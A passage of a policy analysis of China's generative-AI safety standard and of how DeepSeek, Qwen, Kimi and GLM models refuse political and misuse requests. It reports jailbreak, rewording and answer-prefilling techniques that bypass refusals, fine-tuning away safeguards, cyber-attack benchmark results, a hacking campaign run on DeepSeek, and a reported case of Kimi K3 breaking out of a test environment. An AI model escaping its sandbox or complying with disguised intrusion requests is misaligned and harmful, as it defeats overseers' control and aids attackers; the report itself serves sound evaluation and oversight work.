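| Violations of other people's rights (7) | Endangering physical or mental health; violating rights to one's likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or personal information; violating other rights | 20 |
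| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services (2) | Seriously inaccurate content; unreliable content that does not help the user, in fields such as medical information, finance or critical infrastructure | 20 |

The first two groups need more questions per risk than the others and supply all the required topics for the questions that a model should refuse. They are also the only groups the keyword list has to cover. Many foreign lists would also include racial and gender discrimination, as well as privacy and self-harm, which the fourth group covers at least in part. The political items reflect China's own system of content control.

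No risk on the list mentions cyberattacks, malware, or biological or chemical weapons. Five of the entries could cover some help with them, depending on how officials read the words:

- Endangering national security is broad enough to include instructions for attacking a power grid or making a nerve agent.
- Promoting terrorism or extremism covers propaganda. A recipe for a toxin can be useful to a terrorist without promoting anything.
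- Promoting violence has the same limit, and most intrusions into computer systems involve no violence.
- Endangering someone's physical or mental health could apply to a weapon that injures people. It is a poor fit for malware that steals money.
- The entry for other content that laws and regulations prohibit could cover any of these, provided that a law bans the content itself.

A careful company might therefore include questions about weapons or hacking under these headings, but it doesn't have to, since the minimum of 50 questions for national security can all be political. Available examples suggest that people in the field understand the heading as political. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample questions that one of the main drafting bodies helped to write, and that their sellers marketed in 2024 as a supplement to the standard. The samples treat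 advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and the democratisation of Taiwan as undermining national unity. The examples for national security concern negative international opinion of China, and those for terrorism and extremism concern academic research and public art. China Media Project is critical of Chinese censorship and chose striking examples, so the full set may also contain questions about violence or weapons.

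CSET's translators reached a similar view from the text. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, and the official English title uses "security". CSET mostly chose "safety" because it found that the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage.

### The sentence on malware and weapons

The 2024 document did mention these dangers once, in its general provisions, where TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the possibility that generative AI could help write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

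The sentence had little practical effect. It had no test questions or pass mark, and the list of 31 risks had no matching entry. It was in chapter 4, and the compulsory self-assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could ignore it and still report that it met every requirement. The May 2024 draft left it out, as Bit Wise noticed, and the final standard, which DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped to write, does not address the subject. The drafters gave no reason in the text. They may have decided that a standard for public content services was the wrong place for such risks, or that a warning without a test did not belong in a document meant to support testing.

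### What the tests leave out

The tests measure a model's answers to questions, not its capabilities. Assessors do not have to test whether a model could find a weakness in a computer network or plan a dangerous experiment, and a model could gain either ability without its score changing. The standard covers content (text, images, audio and video), so it has no test for a model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself.

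The tests also put little pressure on models. Bit Wise points out that a simple question-and-answer test does not require jailbreaking. In its hypothetical example, a user asks about the Tiananmen Square protests and gets a refusal, then claims to be researching foreign misinformation and asks for examples of the false stories. The model could pass the official test and still supply them. Bit Wise adds that commercial Chinese models resist tricks this simple, partly because the service usually closes the conversation after a refusal. The model's weights do not include that protection.

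China Media Project, by contrast, describes the question bank as a form of red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The final standard partly supports this view. Its chapter on training suggests a bank of questions that can make the particular model produce risky output, and a company would have to look for the model's weak points to compile one. But this bank is only a suggestion, with no required size or pass mark. The 90% test uses the ordinary bank, which only has to cover the 31 risks.

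Neither kind of question tests what someone who holds the weights could do to the model. Under the standard, the provider must watch for malicious inputs, repair problems with further training and assess the model again after important updates. These requirements assume that the provider controls the running model. Because no test covers tampering, a model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions because of deep changes to what it knows gets the same mark as one that refuses just as many but stops refusing after a few minutes of fine-tuning.

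Testing for tamper resistance would require few changes to the existing tests. An assessor could copy the model, fine-tune the copy on a few hundred examples of compliance with forbidden requests, and ask it the same questions again. The difference between the two scores would give a first measure of tamper resistance, at least for the subjects in the question bank.

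## How DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot and Zhipu train and filter for safety

The national standard requires testing a model's unprocessed output, so a company that files a model needs some of its safeguards in the weights. The four developers differ widely in how much they disclose about building these safeguards in. DeepSeek has published test results for one model with and without its external filter, and Alibaba has published a filter as a separate download. Moonshot and Zhipu have published much more about what their newest models can do than about what those models refuse to do.

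### DeepSeek's external filter

DeepSeek gives the fullest account of its safeguards in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025. DeepSeek says it assessed the model's safety because releasing a model openly creates risks of misuse.

On DeepSeek's own services, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords after each exchange. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model at the time, to check against eleven rules. V3 writes an analysis and lists any rules that the answer breaks, and the system then retracts the exchange or leaves it in place. If the question contains none of the keywords, V3 never checks the exchange, so this filter misses any answer that breaks the rules.

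The paper prints the eleven rules in full. One prohibits advice on making weapons, drugs and controlled biochemicals, and on hacking, data theft and online fraud. Others prohibit discriminatory language, false medical advice and instructions for getting around network restrictions. Answers must also comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". No rule names a Chinese political subject, although the requirement to follow local policies could cover all such subjects. DeepSeek describes the keyword list only in general terms.

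DeepSeek's rules go further on weapons and hacking than the national standard's tests do, but they protect only DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek recommends that anyone who builds a service on R1 install a similar system, and the published rules make that fairly easy.

### R1 with and without the filter

To measure the difference, DeepSeek wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each answer as unsafe, safe or a refusal. A safe answer had to address the question and warn the user about the risk. For a harder test, DeepSeek then combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak prompts.

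| DeepSeek's test | R1 weights alone | R1 with filter | V3 weights alone | V3 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions: unsafe answers | 25.2% | 8.5% | 17.6% | 5.3% |
| Plain questions: refusals | 5.6% | 27.3% | 8.1% | 25.4% |
| Jailbreak questions: unsafe answers | 85.9% | 4.3% | 36.4% | 2.3% |
| Jailbreak questions: refusals | 1.9% | 87.3% | 8.9% | 46.5% |
| HarmBench safety score (higher is safer) | 35.0 | 89.3 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
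| Safety score across 50 languages | 74.2 | 85.9 | 75.3 | 86.5 |

The R1 weights contain some safety training, since about 69% of the model's answers to plain questions were safe without the filter. A jailbreak removed most of that protection, but on DeepSeek's own service the filter compensated by refusing almost everything. DeepSeek says open models are more vulnerable because local deployments lack a risk control system.

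The questions about illegal activity, which include terrorism and cybercrime, come closest to misuse. The R1 weights alone gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of them, the highest share among the six models DeepSeek tested, compared with 22.5% for GPT-4o and 14.1% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With its filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6%. The comparison puts R1's weights at a disadvantage because the American companies' results include any filters they run on their own services.

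DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model, so the gap between them must come from later training. The training that taught R1 to reason at length seems to have made its safeguards much easier to bypass. The reasoning text can also be unsafe. When DeepSeek hid R1's reasoning and scored only the final answer, the HarmBench safety score of the weights alone rose from 35.0 to 58.0. A hosted service can hide the reasoning from users, but anyone who runs the weights can read it.

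DeepSeek found that R1 lost many points on HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests, because it supplied copyrighted material such as song lyrics. The HarmBench score therefore exaggerates the danger in one respect, since such material has little to do with weapons or intrusions. The paper's headline averages over six public tests, 95.0 with the filter and 85.9 without it, understate the danger because DeepSeek has a separate unfiltered figure only for HarmBench and uses the same scores for the other five tests in both averages.

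An unsafe rate of 25% would not meet the national standard's requirement that 90% of answers be acceptable. This doesn't show that R1 failed or should have failed its filing, because DeepSeek chose its own questions and definition of unsafe, and the version it filed may have differed from the published one.

### Political content in DeepSeek's tests

DeepSeek's list of 28 kinds of risk partly overlaps with the standard's. Its economic harm heading covers breaches of business ethics, intellectual property infringement, disclosure of trade secrets and unfair competition, almost the same entries as the standard's commercial group. Both lists have a separate heading for discrimination. DeepSeek classes terrorism, violence and pornography as illegal behaviour, while the standard places them among violations of socialist core values.

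The paper has no counterpart to the standard's entries on subversion, separatism and the national image. The standard requires test questions on each of those risks, so DeepSeek presumably has such tests and chose not to publish them, perhaps because a paper for an international journal seemed the wrong place. The paper gives no figures showing how much of R1's political refusal comes from the weights and how much from the filter, so outside testers have had to work that out themselves.

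### What DeepSeek discloses about V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's current generation of models, contains much less information about safety than the R1 paper, even though V4-Pro is far more capable than R1. It has no chapter on safety, and its results chapters cover knowledge, mathematics, coding, long documents, Chinese writing and office work but include no safety benchmark.

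DeepSeek's account of its training data describes filters for quality but none for dangerous or politically forbidden material. DeepSeek removed machine-generated and templated web pages, because a model trained on too much of other models' output can deteriorate, and prioritized scientific papers and technical reports. It otherwise largely kept the data processing it used for V3. Chinese standards call for a political filter, so DeepSeek probably has one and didn't describe it. Because DeepSeek favored scientific papers, the training data may include more of the literature on dangerous subjects.

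After the main training run, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and then trained a single model to reproduce their behaviour, a method called on-policy distillation. The specialists' fields included mathematics, coding, software agents and instruction following. Another specialist may have learned when to refuse, but DeepSeek does not mention one. For tasks that software cannot easily check, DeepSeek had the model grade answers against written criteria. Such criteria could also reward refusals, so this step would suit training both political and misuse refusals, but DeepSeek gives no example of either.

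V4 also handles several small jobs that chatbots usually leave to a separate model, such as deciding whether to search the web. None of the jobs DeepSeek lists is a safety check, but one classifies how authoritative the sources for an answer need to be, which a Chinese service could use to favour official sources on sensitive subjects. DeepSeek says it gave V4 these jobs to shorten waiting times and reduce engineering work.

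V4's weights contain whatever refusal behaviour the model learned from the specialists, but DeepSeek has not reported how much. The R1 appendix remains the best public evidence about the company's filter, though DeepSeek may have changed the filter since then.

### Qwen's downloadable filter

Alibaba makes its external filter, Qwen3Guard, available to everyone. It is a family of models based on Qwen3 that classify text in Chinese, English and other languages as safe or unsafe. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026), a paper on the safety of medical AI models, uses the 8-billion-parameter version as a judge and reports that Alibaba trained it on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses.

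Qwen3Guard uses the label "controversial" for text that is neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. The service treats such text as unsafe in strict mode and lets it through in loose mode. This suits a company that offers the same model under different legal systems, since a Chinese operator could use strict mode and a foreign operator could use loose mode.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tests the generative version on seven public English collections of prompts. It reports F1 scores, which run up to 100 and are high only if a classifier catches most unsafe texts and raises few false alarms. In strict mode, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 100 on HarmBench and 99.5 on SimpleSafetyTests, but only 68.9 on ToxicChat and 68.8 on a set from OpenAI. Alibaba's reported average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each collection, although an operator has to choose a mode before seeing the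 prompts. Strict mode alone averages about 86.

These figures are for English prompts and don't measure how well Qwen3Guard recognises content that is forbidden in China. Even so, a Chinese company that launches a Qwen-based chatbot can use Qwen3Guard for free to screen what users type, as the rules require.

Alibaba has disclosed much less about the safeguards inside Qwen. In DeepSeek's comparison, an older model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, gave unsafe answers to 13.8% of the plain questions and 29.7% of the jailbreak questions. DeepSeek groups Qwen with the open models that lack a filter in local deployment, so these figures probably describe the weights alone. If so, Alibaba had trained its published weights to resist unsafe requests better than DeepSeek had trained those of R1 or V3.

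### Moonshot's silence on Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's release post for Kimi K3 covers coding, research, video editing and the model's architecture. It doesn't mention filtering data for safety, refusal training, red-teaming or external filters. Kimi may still have safeguards, since Moonshot has to file a public chatbot with regulators like any other provider, but a person who downloads K3 cannot learn from the post which safeguards came with it.

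The nearest thing to a safety disclosure for Moonshot's K3 is a paragraph on the model's limitations. Moonshot warns there that K3, which it trained mainly for long and difficult tasks, may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when the user's intention is unclear. The company advises developers who need firm limits to write them into the system prompt or an instruction file that coding agents read. Whoever runs the model controls these instructions and can delete them.

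Study notes on Moonshot AI's 47-page technical report, published on Hugging Face in July 2026, outline the later stages of K3's training. Moonshot fine-tuned the model on examples, used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialists for different fields and levels of effort, and merged them into one model by distillation, much as DeepSeek did with V4. The notes also list an evaluation of K3's cyber capabilities. Such evaluations measure what a model can do when it attempts a task. A high score indicates that safeguards would be useful, but the evaluation doesn't provide them.

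*Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The benchmark, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can build working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The previous best open-weight model had scored 24%, and the leading closed models were still well ahead of K3.

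Moonshot tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal coding benchmark and noted in a footnote to its post that 10% of the tasks had triggered the model's "cyber guard", a protection against hacking. The tasks were written to measure ordinary programming. A similar guard on Moonshot's own service may lower its scores on such benchmarks and annoy paying programmers, so the company has a commercial reason to use one sparingly. The post doesn't mention any guard on K3.

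Moonshot held back K3's weights for eleven days after launch, saying it wanted to work out technical details with the companies that host models and the volunteers who maintain the software for running them. The weights have their own licence, which is more restrictive than the MIT and Apache licences on K3's supporting code. The licence gives Moonshot grounds for legal action against a business that breaks it, but does not affect what the model will do for an anonymous user.

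### Zhipu's delay before publishing GLM-5.3

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 through its coding products and API on 14 August 2026, but said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks for further safety evaluation and hardening, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

The model's skill at hacking probably explains the caution. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu improved it by expanding the later training with more tasks, simulated environments and computing power. In the company's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and far above K3's score a month earlier. On ExploitGym, a related benchmark, it completed 105 tasks within a two-hour limit, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Zhipu said these abilities had grown faster than it expected.

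Zhipu also worked with security teams in China to test its cybersecurity systems on real software. After experts checked the results and removed duplicates, it counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. It set up a public ledger to track them, and 53 had been disclosed by the time of the announcement. My Big Plunge points out that a model able to find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The exercise is good evidence of capability and was useful to the projects, but it did not test whether GLM-5.3 would refuse to help an attacker.

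"Hardening" normally means making a system harder to attack, which for a published model requires changing the weights. Two weeks is far too short to filter the training data and repeat the main training run, so the most likely result is another round of refusal training. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the finished model's safeguards easy to bypass.

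Even so, this episode differs from the other releases because Zhipu held back the weights for a reason not found in the content-security rules. But its reported explanation leaves unclear what would have counted as a failed evaluation, or whether a failure would have stopped publication.

### Base models

A base model is the model that comes out of the main training run, before the developer trains it to hold a conversation or refuse requests. It continues a text instead of answering a question, so most people find it awkward to use. But a person who wants a model without refusals can fine-tune the base model to follow instructions without having to remove any refusal training.

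All four developers have published base models in recent generations. DeepSeek released the base model behind V3 and R1, Alibaba released base versions of several Qwen3 sizes, and Moonshot and Zhipu did the same for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, respectively. These releases help researchers and companies train models for their own purposes.

DeepSeek also published R1-Zero, an intermediate model that it trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without the example conversations it later used for R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero scored 46.6 on a test of following instructions, while R1 scored 83.3. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1-Zero did better, with 75.8 against 71.5. Refusal training on R1 cannot protect this scientific knowledge when R1-Zero is available from the same page.

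### The commitments of December 2024

Chinese companies have also made safety promises outside the filing system. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a voluntary text organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to red-team their models, to be open about what the models can do and where they fail, to protect their data and infrastructure, and to support research on the risks of advanced AI. The promises are general, and a company that breaks one faces no penalty.

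The commitments go beyond the national standard, because red-teaming for severe threats could include weapons and cyberattacks. The signatories' later conduct has been uneven. DeepSeek's R1 appendix reports jailbreak tests and unflattering figures for the unfiltered weights, which is the kind of openness the commitments call for. Zhipu's evaluation before it published GLM-5.3 also fits them. But DeepSeek later released V4 with a technical report that has no safety chapter.

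The commitments may have had little to do with either of the better examples, since both developers had a more immediate reason to act than a general pledge. DeepSeek gives the risks of open publication as the reason for its safety assessment, and reviewers at Nature may have asked for more detail. Zhipu acted after its own tests showed a sudden rise in hacking ability.

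## What the released models refuse: political questions and misuse requests

Academic researchers have put thousands of politically sensitive requests to Chinese models, and British and American government institutes have given the models hacking tasks and asked them about dangerous biology. The results below are for models with their weights unaltered. The models often refused to help with lawful political activity in China but seldom refused a hacking task unless the request openly stated a criminal purpose.

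### Refusal rates on political questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models in 2023 and 2025. They based the questions on Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, and events censored on Chinese social media. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

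BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

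Chinese training data could produce some of these refusals even without regulation, because decades of censorship have removed many subjects from the Chinese web. Pan and Xu therefore repeated the questions in English. The models refused less often in English, but the difference between the languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far fewer of the 30 less sensitive questions in the set. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the four, was released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation having raised refusal rates, but Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it, and they do not claim to have established a cause. They compiled the questions in June 2023, so the list omits subjects that have become sensitive since.

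*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, on requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government.

| Models, asked in English | Refused: China | Refused: foreign democracy | Refused: invented place |
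|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models treated foreign and invented places almost alike, so place names in general do not explain the refusals. Kimi gave the researchers a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but it declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and pointed them to official channels.

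The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to mobilise people and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. Liu and colleagues link this to earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors, since they also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four recognised such criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. These refusals therefore come from the developers' training or filtering, not from a failure to understand the request.

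### Answers that follow the official line

Counting only refusals misses much of the political control in these models. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese and found that the Chinese models deflected in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. Deflecting meant sending the user to official channels or qualifying the answer so heavily that it gave little help. The gap in outright refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was about 20 percentage points in Chinese, compared with about 62 in English.

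In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) found a similar shift over time in downloadable models. He scored answers from 1, for neutral information, to 5, for pure propaganda. In one model family, refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while the propaganda score rose to its maximum. The family is almost certainly Qwen, the only one of which he tested three generations. Frank used another AI model as the judge, and he found that such judges report political evasion two to three times as often as human raters do, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the scores.

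The national standard gives companies a reason to make this change, because it limits refusals of ordinary political questions and answers that follow the official line pass its tests. Neither Frank nor Liu and colleagues tested whether the standard caused what they saw.

Some Chinese models show little sign of political control. Frank also screened 46 models with 32 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects and 32 matching questions on Western ones, pairing Tiananmen Square with the Kent State shootings, for example. Only a few Chinese models treated the two sets differently, and no leading Western model did. An earlier run with eight questions had suggested that the effect was widespread, which is a good reason to distrust such small tests.

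A model that gives a false or evasive answer often still has the facts in its weights. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes Qwen models that refuse, answer falsely or leave out key facts when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers got more truthful answers without changing the weights, for example by writing the first words of the answer and letting the model continue. Their best methods also worked on DeepSeek-R1.

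Most people will rarely see a refusal in ordinary use. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals on a wide range of social issues from July to September 2025. DeepSeek's refusal rate was 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, and its refusals were strongly concentrated on sensitive Chinese subjects such as freedom of speech and the persecution of intellectuals.

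### The hosted service and the downloaded weights

Pan and Xu tested their models through APIs, and a refusal rate measured that way combines the model's own behaviour with any external filter. For example, Liu and colleagues counted a block by Alibaba's platform as a refusal by Qwen. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics in Chinese through DeepSeek's API. The API sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which a person running the weights at home would not get.

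*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) gives a clear example of a filter acting separately from the model. The researchers asked Kimi K2.6 questions about company reports through Moonshot's own API, which refused 20 of them as "high risk". When they sent the same requests to the same Moonshot system through an intermediary, it answered all 20. The names of Chinese political leaders in the reports were the main trigger. Eight of the refusals concerned the liquor company Kweichow Moutai and four concerned a state-owned bank. Six concerned Nintendo, whose annual report contains nothing politically sensitive, so the filter also makes mistakes.

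The weights contain political refusals too. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models discuss Taiwan, cites Naseh and colleagues' finding that R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on R1's output. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites the same work as finding censorship in R1's weights as well as its API. Frank's results also point to the weights, since he ran downloaded copies. Kimi's reply about the petition probably came from the weights too, because it was a composed answer rather than an error message.

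These studies used different questions and models, so their results can't show how many political refusals come from the filter and how many from the weights. DeepSeek published a comparison of R1 with and without its filter, but it has no political category. Someone who downloads a model probably avoids the crude blocks on names and keywords but still gets a model that refuses or slants its answers on the main forbidden subjects.

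### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights.

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Models earn credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. K3 reached that last stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on 20 on average.

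UK AISI and CAISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete, and the model starts with access to the network. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Real networks are harder to attack, since this one had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route.

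K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of work. The institutes probably used a hosted copy, because the weights were not yet public. If so, any filter on that copy did not stop the work either. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that K3 broke out of a UK AISI test environment, although it did not try to attack other companies' websites. They also reported that Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the July results may overstate what K3.1 Pro can do. The results still apply to K3, which remains available for download.

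For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers with no added filter. It first sent 30 requests for help with activities such as writing malicious code, sabotage and evading security software, all with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and used the most effective one. The model still refused most requests, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed.

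CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, in which the model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 never refused, though each task allowed up to 300 messages. CAISI did not state a criminal purpose, and a security researcher might reasonably want the same work done, but an attacker can also leave out the purpose. GLM-5.2's refusals therefore depend heavily on how the user describes the work, and offer little protection against someone who describes an intrusion as a test.

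CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve about 32% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 39.3% for GLM-5.2 and 70.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In its July 2026 analysis, UK AISI called GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Open-weight models therefore trail the best closed ones, but closely enough that their missing safeguards matter.

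### Questions about dangerous biology

CAISI also has a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, which CAISI also tested without added filters, answered even more. Public jailbreaks again tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

CAISI measured whether the models answered and how much relevant detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a detailed answer could contain mistakes that would ruin an experiment. A lack of general scientific knowledge is unlikely to be what would keep the models from answering correctly. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90.4% and GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, while three leading American models scored between 90.9% and 95.5%. The American models' lower answer rates on the sensitive questions therefore probably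 reflect their safeguards more than any gap in knowledge.

The two institutes did not test requests about chemical weapons in either assessment. DeepSeek's own tests of R1 covered illegal activity in general and are now almost two years old.

### Whether the evaluators are fair

CAISI and UK AISI belong to governments that see China as a rival, so readers might suspect them of exaggerating the danger of Chinese models. Outsiders cannot repeat some of the tests because CAISI keeps its malicious requests and biology questions private. When CAISI tested safeguards, it ran the American models with their companies' filters on and the Chinese models without any filters. That comparison is fair for judging the risk of downloaded weights, but not for judging the chatbots that Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot run, because the companies' own filters may block many of the same requests.

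The scores themselves look sound. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing Zhipu's published results for GLM-5.2 on GPQA and a mathematics competition. Its ExploitBench score for the model, 21.4%, is also close to the 24% in the later joint assessment, although CAISI took part in both. CAISI also published findings that favour Zhipu, including that GLM-5.2 is probably harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. R1's unfiltered weights did worse in DeepSeek's own jailbreak tests than GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's.

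The institutes' emphasis on how far K3 trails American models is harder to judge. It is evidence against the suspicion that they want to cause alarm, but a government might also want to announce that a competitor is behind.

### Political strictness and misuse

Whether a model refuses political requests is a poor guide to whether it refuses misuse requests. Kimi K2.6 refused to help organise a lawful petition in Chinese cities but answered sensitive biology questions more often than GLM-5.2 did. DeepSeek was among the models that refused 86% of political requests about China, and it also answered more of the biology questions than GLM-5.2.

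Liu and colleagues compared how often models refused 58 political requests that would help an authoritarian government, such as rigging an election or censoring the press, and 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The difference in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But they tested only eight models, and when they reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" in every possible way, 24% of the assignments produced a gap at least that large. The gap also vanished when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that Chinese models as a group are stricter on politics than on other harms, or support the idea that strictness on politics makes models refuse more misuse requests.

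Frank's measurements inside the models suggest why political refusals and misuse refusals can vary independently. He compared the internal signal that marks a question as politically sensitive with the one that marks a request as harmful, on a scale where 1 means the two signals point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The value was about 0.05 in the models of three laboratories, but 0.93 in the early layers of a fourth laboratory's. So in most of these models, more training on political refusals would probably do little to improve misuse refusals. Frank used small models, and the largest ones may work differently.

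Political refusals can also be easy to get around. Liu and colleagues ran software that reworded each refused request up to 64 times without changing what was requested. The Chinese models eventually complied with 74.5% of the English requests they had first refused. Across all the models, how often a model refused was almost unrelated to how well it resisted rewording, and only Claude and Gemini both refused often and resisted rewording well. Liu and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

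English-language tests could miss safeguards that work only in Chinese. For politics, the evidence is mixed. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English, while Liu and colleagues found that deflection replaced many refusals in Chinese, so a count of refusals in English can be too high or too low for Chinese. For misuse, the concern is reasonable, because CAISI presumably wrote its requests in English and Chinese companies test their models mostly for a Chinese regulator. But when DeepSeek tested R1 in both languages, the unfiltered weights still gave many unsafe answers. Language also matters less in a task like ExploitBench, which is mostly computer code. In the attacks of October 2026, the operators gave their instructions in Chinese, and the work still went ahead.

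### DeepSeek in the attacks of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike published its findings on Vapor Panda, a hacking group that it links to China. The group had begun using ARTEX, an open-source program for automated attacks, on 17 October. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that over the next 11 days a single ARTEX controller targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. These included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

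ARTEX is the software around the model. It gives the model a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. A human operator stayed in charge and stepped in at decision points. The agents tried several routes into a network at once and switched to another when one failed, according to CrowdStrike, quoted in the National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). In one intrusion the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a human could type up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

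CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside the networks of nine organisations, where the group installed a backdoor called BloodAlchemy. The company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised, a figure that includes cases where it had only moderate confidence.

CrowdStrike's findings are strong evidence that a DeepSeek model can do useful work in a real intrusion, but weaker evidence about what the model refuses. It is unclear from the press accounts which DeepSeek model the group used, whether it ran through DeepSeek's API or on private machines, and whether the group had altered it first. DeepSeek could have seen the requests and closed the account only if the group used its API. Even an unaltered model might have complied, since ARTEX is presented as a tool for authorised security tests, and GLM-5.2 never refused comparable work when CAISI tested it.

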